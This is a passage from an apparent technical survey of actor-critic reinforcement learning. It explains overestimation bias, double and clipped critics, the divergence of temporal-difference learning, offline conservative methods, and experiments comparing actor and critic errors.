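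Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning (2010), keeps two sets of estimates, trained on separate experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. When all ten actions are worth 0, the second set's estimate for the chosen action averages 0, because its errors did not affect the choice. When the actions differ in value, the method underestimates. In the robot's two-action comparison, the first set picks recharging 81% of the time and waiting 19%, so the second set's value averages 11.01, which is 0.24 too low. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) proposes an intermediate estimator to balance the upward bias of a single set against the downward bias of a pair. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) proves that any values double Q-learning settles on are the true values of a policy that picks actions with randomness like that in the robot example. These values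 can therefore be consistent with one another but lower than the best possible.

### The same bias in a gradient-trained actor

In an agent such as DDPG, the critic's target uses the value of the actor's next action instead of a maximum over actions, and the actor takes small steps in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. The critic's errors therefore influence the actor's choices. If the errors were independent of those choices, they would tend to average out. *Gradual Transition* illustrates this by adding fresh random noise to the values in each target. Targets that took the maximum drove the estimates above the optimal values, while targets that averaged over the policy's actions were less biased.

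Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the paper that introduced TD3, prove that this dependence can produce overestimation. They compare two updates of equal length from the same starting policy. One follows the critic's gradient and gives a policy π_approx. The other follows the gradient of the true action values and gives π_true, which no real agent could compute. If the step is small enough, two inequalities hold on average over the states the old policy visits:

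- The critic's value for π_approx is at least its value for π_true.
- The true value of π_true is at least the true value of π_approx.

Each inequality holds because a function's gradient points in the direction in which that function rises fastest. This is true only locally, so either inequality could fail if the step is long and the function is curved. The steps also need to be equal in length, since a longer step in a less steep direction could increase the function more.

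Fujimoto and colleagues must also assume that the critic does not underestimate the value of π_true, because neither inequality compares the critic's estimates with the true values. The three statements then form a chain of inequalities.

critic's value of π_approx ≥ critic's value of π_true ≥ true value of π_true ≥ true value of π_approx

The critic therefore overestimates the policy that its own gradient produced, or at best values it correctly.

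A small example shows how much the result depends on the premise. Suppose an actor sets two forces, x and y, both initially 0. The true value of an action is x, while the critic's estimate is x + y. A step of length 0.1 along the true gradient leads to x = 0.1 and y = 0, where the estimate and the true value are both 0.1, so the premise holds. A step of the same length along the critic's gradient leads to x = y = 0.071, where the estimate is 0.141 and the true value is 0.071, so the critic overestimates the action by 0.071. Subtracting 0.5 from all the critic's estimates breaks the premise but leaves the slope unchanged. The actor therefore makes the same move, but the critic now underestimates the new action by 0.43.

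Without the premise, then, the result may not be an overestimate. Adding the two inequalities still shows that the critic's error, its estimate minus the true value, is at least as high at π_approx as at π_true. In the example, the error is −0.43 at π_approx and −0.5 at π_true. Following the critic instead of the true value therefore pushes the error toward overestimation, but a critic that starts with a large enough underestimate can still underestimate afterward.

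The premise is mild for an ordinary critic. The position of π_true doesn't depend on the critic's errors, so if those errors average zero there over many training runs, the premise holds on average, and so does the conclusion for small enough steps. The premise is much less likely to hold for a critic designed to be pessimistic. Fujimoto and colleagues also treat updates of unequal length, for which they need the stricter condition that the critic is, on average, exactly right at the old policy and for some distance towards π_true.

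One update may add very little bias, but the bias can accumulate over many updates, because the next targets use the value of the overrated action and the next actor update starts from a critic that has already learned the error. Fujimoto and colleagues found clear overestimation in simulated walking and hopping tasks. When the critic overestimates, closer agreement between actor and critic can be a bad sign. An actor that lags behind has adapted less to the critic's latest errors, so it may have a larger greedy gap and a less inflated value.

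### How errors add up

A critic that learns from its own later estimates also inherits their errors. Fujimoto and colleagues write this out using the residual, the expected temporal-difference error for an action. If some residual remains after training, the critic's estimate equals the expected discounted sum of rewards minus residuals:

Q(s,a) = E[(r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + …]

A residual of −0.1 at every step raises every estimate by 1 when γ = 0.9 and by 10 when γ = 0.99. Maximisation bias accumulates in the same way. Suppose the ten worthless actions all lead back to the same state, and fresh unit errors affect each target. The estimates then settle at about 13.8, the solution of Q = 0.9 × (Q + 1.54), although no action earns any reward.

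Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Warm-Start Actor-Critic*, trace such errors through the actor as well, for agents that begin with a policy trained in advance. They express the policy's value after each round of training as the value an exact update would have given, plus a term for the critic's error and a term for the actor's. If the errors are biased and not negligible, even a very good starting policy does not let the agent reach the optimum, and Wang and colleagues derive lower bounds on the shortfall.

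*Neural Actor--Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) makes a similar division for actors that sample actions from a Boltzmann distribution. Its bound on the shortfall after K rounds includes two distances for each round. The first is between the actor's actual probabilities and those computed from the critic's estimates. The second is between the probabilities computed from the critic's estimates and those computed from the true values. Comparing the actor with the critic can detect only the first distance. The bound discounts errors from earlier rounds by a factor of γ per round.

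Changing the policy slowly may also reduce the critic's error. Gao, Chao and colleagues (2021), in *Error Controlled Actor-Critic Method to Reinforcement Learning*, treat each round of critic training as adapting an old estimate to a new policy. Their upper bound on the critic's error includes the change in the critic's targets between rounds, so the bound is smaller when successive policies are similar. Their algorithm therefore penalises large changes in the actor's action probabilities. A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error, but they report that the error did fall in simulated control tasks.

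### The lower of two critics

Van Hasselt's pair of estimates did not transfer easily to actor-critic agents. Double DQN, the neural-network version, avoids training a second critic by using the current network to choose the action and the target network, a slowly updated copy, to estimate its value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial fix. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the equivalent method for an actor made little difference, because the actor changes so slowly that the current network and its copy are nearly the same. Training two actors and two critics, and using each critic to evaluate the other's actor, worked better. But the critics shared stored experience and learned from each other's estimates, so in some states the critic used as a check gave an even higher value than the one the actor had trained on.

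Their solution, the clipped double critic, is to use whichever value is lower:

target = r + γ·min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′))

Here a′ is the actor's next action, and both values come from target networks. TD3 also adds a little random noise to a′ to reduce the influence of narrow, mistaken peaks in the critic. Both critics train towards the same target, but the single actor learns to maximize only Q₁. An actor at the peak of Q₁ will usually not be at the peak of Q₂, so its greedy gap depends on which critic the experimenter uses to measure it.

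Taking the lower of two critics' estimates can cause underestimation. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) calculates the bias for two critics with independent normal errors of mean μ and standard deviation σ. The lower estimate has an average error of μ − σ/√π, or about μ − 0.56σ. Taking the minimum therefore cancels an existing overestimate of 0.56σ, but it produces an underestimate when the critics are unbiased. If the bias recurs in every target, it accumulates as maximisation bias does. In a state that always leads back to itself with no reward, errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would hold the estimate at about −5.1 when γ = 0.9, although the true value is 0.

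*Hybrid TD3* acknowledges that independence is an idealisation, because both critics learn from the same data. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the reduction becomes σ√((1 − ρ)/π), which is 0.40σ at a correlation of 0.5, 0.18σ at 0.9, and zero when both critics make identical errors.

Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because the actor avoids actions with underestimated values, so those values do not spread through later policy updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes underestimation as usually the less dangerous error, since it may slow improvement, while overestimation can drive the actor towards actions with falsely high values. But an underestimate can persist because the agent stops collecting the data that would correct it when it avoids the action.

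Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates can change how states rank as well as lower their estimated values. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10, where the critics' errors have a standard deviation of 1, and another leads to a state worth 10.5, where the standard deviation is 2. The lower estimates average 9.44 and 9.37, so the worse state ranks higher. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this preference for states with more certain values an advantage because it leads to safer updates. The preference also means that the critic no longer estimates expected reward alone.

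"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" proves that clipped double Q-learning converges to the optimal values if it stores them in tables and keeps sampling every action in every state. Both tables move towards the same target by the same fraction, so the difference between them shrinks at every update until taking the minimum no longer reduces overestimation. With neural networks, the method's benefit depends on the two critics continuing to make different errors, which the proof doesn't cover.

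Several recent proposals adjust the amount of pessimism. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) replaces the minimum with a target based on an expectile, a kind of average that can weight low estimates more heavily than high ones. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces overestimation to random variation in the one-step targets and proves an upper bound on it, assuming that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. Under that assumption, subtracting an amount based on the estimated variance is enough to control the bias. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) uses a larger group of critics and separates their shared, systematic error from the noise caused by random starting weights and training. Averaging many critics reduces the noise but not the shared error. None of these methods can determine the shared error from the spread of the estimates alone.

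### Divergence with a single weight

Maximisation bias arises from choosing among estimates, but a critic can also fail while evaluating a fixed policy. In the simplest example, the critic has a single weight w and values one state at w and another at 2w. The first state always leads to the second. Every reward is 0, so both states have a true value of 0, and w = 0 gives the correct values.

Suppose training replays only the transition from the first state to the second. The temporal-difference error is 0 + γ·2w − w = (2γ − 1)w. The first state's value rises one for one with w, so each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the factor is 1.08.

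| Updates | Value of first state | Value of second state | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 47 | 94 | 38 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 1,760 |

Each update raises the first state's value toward its target. But the same weight also sets the second state's value, which rises twice as fast and raises the target too. A smaller step size slows the growth without stopping it. With any γ above 0.5, every starting weight except zero moves away from the correct answer.

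On-policy data would also include transitions from the second state. Suppose the episode ends there with probability 0.05 at each step and otherwise stays in the same state. The average temporal-difference error from the second state is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 2w − 2w = −0.29w, and each update from it multiplies w by 0.942. An agent that follows the policy makes twenty such updates, on average, for each one from the first state. One update from the first state and exactly twenty from the second multiply w by about 0.33, so w shrinks quickly towards zero. If the two states were updated equally often, w would still grow, because each pair of updates would multiply it by 1.08 × 0.942, or about 1.02.

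*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses this example, which John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997, to explain what Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad". Learning can become unstable when it combines function approximation, targets that use the critic's own estimates, and off-policy data. In the example, the shared weight is the function approximation, the 2w in the target is the critic's own estimate, and the missing updates from the second state make the data off-policy.

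*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) states that, in general, stability of a linear critic requires its discounted values at the next step to be smaller in average size than its values at the states and actions in the data. If the data follow the policy's long-run behaviour, the states before and after a step have the same distribution, so any γ below 1 satisfies this condition. The one-weight example fails it because the values before and after the step are w and 2w, and discounting reduces the 2w only to 1.8w.

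*Why Target Networks Stabilise* cites examples in which nonlinear critics diverge even with on-policy data. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, describe a different failure, in which an agent evaluates each policy on-policy, switches to the actions it now rates highest, and cycles between policies forever. Stable evaluation of one policy therefore doesn't guarantee that repeated improvement will converge on one policy.

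Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that target networks delay the one-weight divergence but do not prevent it. If the critic fits its target completely before each copy to the target network, w grows by a factor of 1.8 per copy. Adding a second learnable number, u, can help more. In their example, the value of each state is w times its feature plus u, and w and u are trained with equally frequent updates from the two states. The values first grow, then return to zero.

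"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" also tested for divergence in deep Q-learning agents playing 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game. True values could not exceed 100. Estimates passed that limit in 61% of the runs with ordinary Q-learning, and some exceeded a million before falling back, but none became infinite. Larger networks were less stable, contrary to the paper's hypothesis. The one-weight example is therefore a poor guide to how such runs end, though it explains how estimates can reach impossible levels during training. These agents had no separate actor, and the runs were shorter than those needed for top scores.

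*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) presents a method for linear critics that gives some updates more weight than others so that the expected update is stable under off-policy training. Because the method only reweights updates, it can correct for states that appear too rarely but not for states that never appear.

The mechanism also matters outside control problems. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives another two-state example in which the true values are zero and the critic's estimates move steadily away from them. According to the note, the same divergence can occur when researchers use temporal-difference methods to estimate models of people's choices, if the targets assume a fixed reference action in each state rather than the behaviour in the data.

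### Fixed datasets

An agent that is still interacting with its environment can correct some of its critic's mistakes. If the critic overrates an action, the actor tries it and the result lowers the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot make this correction because it learns entirely from a fixed dataset.

Suppose the robot's records come from a controller that always waited or recharged on a low battery. A neural-network critic still extrapolates a value for searching from other cases. This value may be 12, which exceeds the 11.25 for recharging, so the actor chooses to search. If the robot were learning in the office, about three searches with a step size of 0.1 would usually bring the estimate below 11.25. With fixed records, the critic has no low-battery searches from which to correct the estimate.

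The error also spreads to actions that the data cover well. The critic's target for waiting on a low battery depends on the actor's next action, which is now to search, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. But a robot that searches on every low battery earns only 5.7 from that state, so waiting once before searching is worth about 6.1.

In 2019 Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup named this problem extrapolation error. The critic can fit every record perfectly and still be wrong about the actor's choices, because no record includes them. More training on the same records adds no evidence about those actions. Maximisation bias makes the problem worse, since the actor searches all the untested actions for the one with the highest estimated value.

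One response to overestimation is to make the critic conservative about unfamiliar actions. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, describes two ways to do this, either subtracting a measure of uncertainty from the value estimate or replacing the estimate with a lower bound. It treats the clipped double critic, which takes the minimum of two networks' estimates, as a practical form of this approach. But two networks trained on the same data may err in the same direction when they extrapolate, in which case the minimum is also wrong.

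Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and three colleagues published in 2020, uses a more direct penalty. While the critic fits its usual targets, an extra term lowers its values for actions that the actor favours and raises its values for actions in the data. If the critic stores a separate value for each action, the result has a simple form:

conservative value = target − c·(actor's probability ÷ data's probability − 1)

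Here c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the records do contain a few searches, whose lucky outcomes gave a target of 12. With c = 0.3, the values on a low battery might be as follows.

| Action | Actor's probability | Share of data | Ordinary target | Conservative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60% | 5% | 12 | 8.7 |
| Recharge | 30% | 45% | 11.25 | 11.35 |
| Wait | 10% | 50% | 10 | 10.24 |

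Recharging now ranks first. The penalty has not discovered that searching is bad, however. It would have lowered the value just as much if 12 had been correct, and a conservative agent would then miss a good action. If the actor reduced searching to 5%, matching the data, the penalty would disappear and the value would return to 12. The method works by keeping the actor near the behaviour in the records, and its success depends on how good that behaviour was. (Choosing how to turn a trained critic into a policy is a further problem.)

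*B3C* (2025) tries to limit overestimation without this general pessimism when several agents learn from a fixed dataset. It caps each critic target at the highest return in the dataset, or at a multiple of that return. It uses the highest return rather than the average because the learned policy should do better than the policy that produced the data. In the one-weight example, where the best recorded return is 0, such a cap would make a positive w shrink towards zero instead of diverging. A negative w would still diverge because the cap sets no lower limit. The cap would also fail to correct the robot's false value of 12 if any recorded run had a higher return, so *B3C* combines it with a term that keeps the actor close to the recorded actions.

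*A Tutorial* finds a gap between the guarantees for pessimistic methods and the algorithms in use. The guarantees require a region around the critic's solution that contains the true values with high probability, but conservative Q-learning does not construct one. They also assume that the critic can represent the values it has to learn. *A Tutorial* argues that the algorithms need such assumptions to work, and cites problems with simple, piecewise linear dynamics whose optimal values are too complex for a critic to learn precisely.

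## Simulation experiments that track the actor and critic during training

A proof can show that an actor tends to favour overrated actions, but not how far the critic's estimates will drift from the actual returns in a given task. Fujimoto and colleagues measured this drift in 2018 while training DDPG for a million steps on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes, which started from states in the agent's stored experience and followed its current policy.

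The critic's value estimates were clearly higher than the returns on both robots, but the clipped double critic removed most of the excess. This comparison checks the critic against real rewards, not against the actor. Because it averages over many states, it also can't show whether the errors distort the critic's ranking of actions, which the actor follows.

### Holding the actor still

A critic's value estimates could become inflated through its own training or through its interaction with the actor. To separate these causes, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on Hopper with a fixed policy and with one that kept learning from the current critic. They also varied how far the target networks moved toward the newest weights at each update, using 1%, 10% or 100% of the distance.

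With a fixed policy, the value estimates ended up similar at every target network update speed, although they fluctuated more when the target networks copied the newest weights immediately. Fast target updates made the estimates diverge when the actor was also learning. The task and the critic's learning rule were the same in both conditions, so the divergence depended on how the actor responded to the critic. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a loop in which overestimation makes the policy worse, which in turn makes the estimates less accurate.

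The experiment covers only one robot. It doesn't show that fixed policies are safe in general, since the one-weight critic diverged while evaluating a fixed policy.

### Delaying the actor

TD3 updates its actor only once for every two critic updates, to weaken the loop between the two. Fujimoto and colleagues removed this delay and the double critic in separate tests, and averaged the final scores over ten runs of a million steps. The tests included two more robots, the four-legged Ant and a running robot called HalfCheetah.

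| Robot | Full TD3 | Without the delay | Without the double critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,305 | 2,407 | 1,837 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 3,754 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 4,696 | 2,579 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,591 | 9,793 |

Removing the delay in actor updates lowered the score by 27% on Hopper and 10% on Ant, and raised it by 3% or less on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Removing the double critic lowered the score by 44% on both Hopper and Walker2d and by 80% on Ant, and raised it slightly on HalfCheetah. On these tasks, reducing the critic's overestimation mattered much more than slowing the actor.

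Even the benefit on Ant is uncertain. The ablation scores have no measure of spread, but full TD3's best scores on Ant, a related measure, had a standard deviation of about 1,000 across ten runs, more than twice the drop in score from removing the delay. On Hopper, the standard deviation was 115 and the drop was 897, so chance is a less likely explanation there. The test also doesn't isolate the actor's speed, because TD3 updates the target networks on the same schedule as the actor and the delay slows both.

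Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay between actor updates to further limit the build-up of errors. They kept the delay at two critic updates because they trained the critics only once per time step, and an actor with too few updates would hardly learn.

### How often to update each part

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, varied the ratio of updates much more widely. They analysed over 33,000 runs on a task that they built from the records of a water treatment plant in Alberta. A pump has to hold the flow of water at a set level, and a conventional controller adjusts the pump's speed according to the error in the flow. The agent chooses the controller's three settings. The simulator then runs the pump for 55 seconds and returns one reward for how closely the flow matched its target. The agent then chooses again for the same problem. The task has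 no transitions between states, so an action's value is its expected reward, and the critic never has to learn from its own estimates of later rewards.

Shah and colleagues ran each setting ten times, with 5,000 choices per run. They judged the settings by average reward and by how much the reward varied from run to run, measured as the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean.

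One study compared fixed update schedules with an adaptive one, which trains the critic until its mean squared error on a batch of data falls below 0.001, or until it has made 100 updates, before the actor learns. The worst fixed schedule made one critic update for every ten actor updates. Its results varied about 11 times as much as the adaptive schedule's when the actor sampled from a normal distribution, and 5 times as much when the actor sampled from a beta distribution, which cannot produce settings outside the permitted range. Fixed schedules with 10 or 100 critic updates per choice performed comparably to the adaptive one, but an operator has to find the right number first.

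These results support the old rule that the critic should learn faster, but the same study found that a fast actor can help. Under the adaptive schedule, raising the actor's updates from 1 to 30 per choice gave actors with a beta distribution higher and steadier rewards with all three algorithms. Actors with a normal distribution gained little, and the variation in their rewards rose fourfold with soft actor-critic and roughly doubled with the other two.

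The number of critic updates therefore seems to matter mainly because more updates make the critic accurate before the actor learns from it. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because variation also doubled for PPO, which learns no action values in this task and so has no action-value errors to pass on.

More updates and larger steps both make an actor learn faster, but they carry different risks. With a normal distribution and a high critic learning rate, multiplying the actor's learning rate by ten made the rewards collapse, whereas ten times as many actor updates left them fairly stable.

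Shah and colleagues expect the adaptive schedule to also help in tasks with many states, but leave that test to later work. The critic's accuracy would be harder to monitor in those tasks. In the pump task, the batch error compares the critic's estimates with rewards the agent received. In a sequential task, the temporal-difference error compares them partly with the critic's own estimates for later states, so the error can be small while the values are wrong.

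### Whether a slow actor filters out noise

Some changes in a critic's ranking of actions are noise, and an actor that is slow to follow them might do better. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul et al., 2022) measured how often the top-rated action changes in two agents, Double DQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games. Both agents use forms of Q-learning with no separate actor, so their policy is to take the action the critic rates highest. After one update, that action had changed in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

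At such rates, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its top-rated action about a million times in the average state. Many of these changes bring no improvement. In Pong, the rate was still about 5% per update after the score had stopped rising.

If an actor matched such a critic in every state, one more critic update would make the two disagree in nearly a tenth of them, which affects any count of disagreements. The greedy gap could still be small, because a slight error can reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal values. Consistent with this, a variant of the algorithm that widens the differences between action values changed its top action much less often.

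Schaul and colleagues attribute the changes to noisy updates of a deep network, where each update can alter the values of all states. The rate of change stayed high when they held the data distribution constant and when they trained the critic on complete observed returns. It dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear critic.

In principle, an actor that takes small steps can average out such noise, because each step follows a slightly different version of the critic. Suppose one action is worth 0.1 more than another, and each version's estimate of the difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single version then ranks the worse action first 42% of the time, while the average of 100 versions does so only 2% of the time. Successive versions of a real critic share most of their errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

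Each actor update in TD3 follows only the newest critic, so TD3's delay does not average anything in this way. Acting from an old copy of the critic does not average anything either, because the copy keeps the errors it had when the agent made it. But it does keep the policy constant between copies, and Schaul and colleagues used this to find out what the rapid policy changes contribute. Their Double DQN agents acted from a copy refreshed every 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates.

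A constant policy lowered scores in some games, even though the agents still took a random action 1% of the time. It should have raised scores if the changes were harmful noise. With a constant policy and no random actions, learning collapsed in most games. Agents that acted from the newest critic often learned well without random actions, so the changing rankings evidently provided exploration. Agents that refreshed the copy at least every 1,000 updates or so kept most of the benefit, so far fewer changes would have been enough. An actor that filters out its critic's noise may therefore need another source of exploration.

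Schaul and colleagues left open whether agents with a separate actor change as quickly, although one preliminary result suggested that some do. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) analyses how the changes would spread in such agents. Training the actor on a batch of states also shifts its output in other states that depend on the same weights. To a first approximation, the shift in another state is the critic's slope at the trained state multiplied by a measure of how much the two states depend on the same weights. The critic's values shift in the same way, with the temporal-difference error in place of the slope.

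A shift in the critic changes the gradients the actor follows next, and a shift in the actor changes the actions used to compute the critic's next targets. Tang and Berseth argue that these effects can accumulate and amplify one another. They penalise changes in the outputs for a separate batch of states, and report that this reduced the unwanted changes and improved learning in several types of agent. A slow actor picks up less of the critic's noise at each step, but it also produces some noise itself.

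### An accurate critic beside a wrong actor

An actor can also settle on the wrong action while its critic's values are nearly right. In *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs*, Cohen, Hebner and colleagues (2026) could measure both errors because they chose the correct answers first and built problems to fit them. A Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is the condition that the best possible values satisfy in continuous time. The values in these problems are costs, so the actor should minimize them.

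In one problem, a point moves at random inside a ten-dimensional ball until it leaves. The actor sets a single number, the control, which affects both the point's drift and the strength of its random motion. The critic's mean squared error settled at about 0.0005 and the actor's at about 3.35. The corresponding root-mean-square errors are about 0.02 for the critic, where typical values are around 0.7, and about 1.8 for the actor, where the correct control is around 2.3.

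The actor and critic had reached what Cohen and colleagues call a false fixed point, where the control is wrong but neither update changes anything. The actor's training lowers the Hamiltonian, which is the current rate of cost plus the expected rate of change in the critic's estimate of future cost. The Hamiltonian works like an action value over an instant. The actor stops changing wherever the Hamiltonian's slope is zero, which may be at a local minimum, much as an actor can stop at a local peak of Q. The critic learns the correct value of the actor's control, so it stops changing too.

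A critic can be close to the right values and still give the actor the wrong slope, as happens here. If the critic had learned the optimal values exactly, the Hamiltonian in this problem would have a single minimum, at the correct control. The trap exists because the critic has learned the values of a slightly worse policy. The Hamiltonian multiplies the curvature of the critic's remaining error by a factor that grows with the fourth power of the control, while the penalty for a wrong control grows only about linearly.

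The actor's large error also causes little loss. An error of 1.8 adds a loss of just over 1 per unit of time, and the random motion carries the point out of the ball within about 0.1 units on average, so the total loss is around 0.1 at most. An actor's distance from the best action is a poor guide to the greedy gap unless the difference in value is also known.

Cohen and colleagues then made the penalty a hundred times stronger. After about 105 rounds of training, the actor and critic came very close to the true solution, but they then moved away and stayed at a false one for thousands of rounds before the actor's error fell to 0.126. When the researchers instead made the random motion independent of the control, the Hamiltonian had no false minima, and the actor's and critic's errors both fell steadily to below 0.0003. They also prove that any fixed point is optimal for very wide networks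 under a condition of this kind.

The failure occurred even though the critic learned faster than the actor. The learning rates in these runs shrank as the two-timescale theorems require, with the actor's falling faster than the critic's. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee only convergence to a stationary point.

In another of their problems, the actor's outputs grew in most runs until they hit the permitted limit of 1,000. The drift grew exponentially with these outputs, while the penalty for wrong outputs grew only as a power of the error. Wherever the critic's slope towards the edge of the ball was slightly too low, the actor could keep reducing its estimated cost by raising its outputs. In a representative run, the actor's mean squared error was about 5,800, while the critic's was only 0.008.

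Lower learning rates reduced the actor's error to 1.1 but left the critic's at 0.22. No longer rewarding the actor once the estimated improvement became implausibly large worked better, reducing the actor's error to 0.023 and the critic's to 0.0035. In this problem, unlike the previous one, the actor would have done better if it had not changed.

### Actors that are too small

An actor network may be too small to represent the policy that the critic's values favour. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, tested this in soft actor-critic by shrinking the actor to 32%, 5% and 1% of its usual number of weights while keeping the critics at full size. Scores on simulated control tasks fell as the actor shrank. The critics also overfitted more, meaning their errors on data from a separate run grew relative to their errors on their own training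 data.

Lack of capacity was not the main reason smaller actors scored lower. When Mastikhina and colleagues trained a full-sized actor on data collected by a smaller one, the full-sized actor scored lower the smaller the other actor was. The smallest actor generally scored higher when trained on a full-sized actor's data, especially in the tasks where shrinking had done the most harm. Using the full-sized actor's data throughout training sometimes made the small actor worse, possibly because its own mistakes never appeared in the data and so went uncorrected. In agents that learned from images, better data made little difference.

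Mastikhina and colleagues attribute the poor data to critics that underestimate values and so discourage exploration. Soft actor-critic, like TD3, uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Replacing the lower estimate with the mean or the higher one improved the small actors considerably, and in one hopping task a small actor then outperformed the full-sized actor that used the lower estimate. Using the mean also helped full-sized actors that received only a third of their normal inputs.

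However, the evidence that the critics underestimate values is indirect. Mastikhina and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with those of the full-sized agent, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues had compared estimates with returns. A weaker policy gets lower returns, so its estimated values should be lower even if the critic is exactly right. Several methods of regularising the critics also raised the estimates without improving the scores much. Using the mean or the maximum may therefore help by widening exploration, whether or not it makes the estimates more accurate.

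The result limits the argument that underestimation is the safer error, because missing out on data seems to hurt small actors more than full-sized ones. The size of the difference is uncertain because Mastikhina and colleagues used the default training settings for every size of actor, and other settings might suit small actors better.

### What simulated control tasks cannot show

These experiments measured values, actions and scores, but they did not track the greedy gap during training or test whether the critic's preferred action would have led to more reward than the actor's. A simulator would allow both.

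These measurements required true answers, which are rarely available elsewhere. Fujimoto and colleagues could run 1,000 episodes under a fixed policy, and Cohen and colleagues had written the solutions themselves. An engineer at a water plant can't rerun the same minute a thousand times, and may see the agent make an odd choice and be unable to tell whether the actor or the critic caused it.

Simulated tasks also tend to stay the same from start to finish. The pump that Shah and colleagues simulated followed one fitted curve throughout, while real pumps wear and their operating conditions change. If the plant changed, an actor that learns slowly would fall behind both the plant and the critic, and the critic's stored data would go out of date. Shah and colleagues note that different components might determine reliability under such conditions.

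The reward, too, is correct by definition in these tasks. An agent that learns an ugly gait in Hopper has succeeded if the gait scores well. Comparing a critic's predictions with the returns can show that it predicts reward badly, but not that the reward is a poor measure of what the designers wanted. An actor that fails to follow an accurate critic of a badly chosen reward counts as a failure in all these experiments, even if the designers would have preferred its behaviour.

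## Experiments that let the critic choose the action

An experimenter can test a disagreement between actor and critic by generating several candidate actions in each state, taking the one the critic rates highest, and comparing the returns with those of the actor alone. Higher returns show that the critic correctly identified better actions than the actor's, while lower returns show that the critic's ranking was misleading.

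### Several actors and one critic

Jain and colleagues built tasks in which a gradient-trained actor is likely to get stuck. In their restricted versions of Hopper and Walker2d, an action is valid only if it lies inside one of several randomly placed balls in the space of joint torques. The simulator replaces any other action with zero torque, so all invalid actions have the same effect and the true value is flat between the balls. An actor that has settled in one ball has no gradient to follow towards a better one.

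Their remedy keeps the original actor, adds others, and executes whichever proposed action has the highest Q. Since the original actor's proposal is always among the candidates, the chosen action's Q is never lower than that proposal's, so the greedy gap cannot grow. If Q is exact, the policy improvement theorem makes the combined policy at least as good as the original. The paper also states that repeating this procedure leads to the optimal policy, but the proof in its appendix shows only that the procedure converges to some policy, which may be a local optimum.

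Extra actors help only if they find different peaks. Jain and colleagues therefore train each new actor on an altered version of the critic:

Ψ(s,a) = max(Q(s,a), Q(s,a₀))

Here a₀ is the first actor's action. If the critic has peaks of 8 and 10, as in the cart example, and the first actor is stuck at the lower one, Ψ raises every value below 8 to 8. This flattens the lower peak and leaves only the part of the higher one above 8. A third actor would use the value of the better of the first two actions as its threshold. The flattened regions give no gradient, so a separate network learns a smoothed approximation of Ψ that can still guide the new actor towards the higher peak.

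With three actors, this method outperformed a single TD3 actor across seven tasks with ten runs each. It also outperformed sampling actions near the actor's choice, training several actors on the same critic, and running an evolutionary search over actions. The gains levelled off as Jain and colleagues added more actors. In one comparison, extra actors raised the return from about 1,100 to 3,500 and the computing time from 0.062 to 0.122 seconds.

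The most direct evidence on whether the actor or the critic was wrong comes from an agent trained with three actors. When Jain and colleagues removed the two extra actors after training and left the critic unchanged, the agent's returns fell substantially. The actions the critic rated higher had been earning more reward, so the error was in the remaining actor. Retraining did not fix the problem, since periodically resetting the weights of a TD3 agent in a maze task never improved on ordinary TD3. In the unrestricted versions of the locomotion tasks, the extra actors did not help because a single actor could already reach the best action.

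The actor can also avoid local peaks by changing how it searches. *Actor-Expert* (Lim, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) trains the actor with the cross-entropy method, which samples actions and makes the highest-rated ones more likely. The samples can land on separate peaks, so the actor does not depend on the slope at one point. In a small problem with two peaks, Actor-Expert learned the best action, while critics restricted to simpler shapes failed. The method matched or beat its competitors on four standard control tasks.

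### Control without an actor

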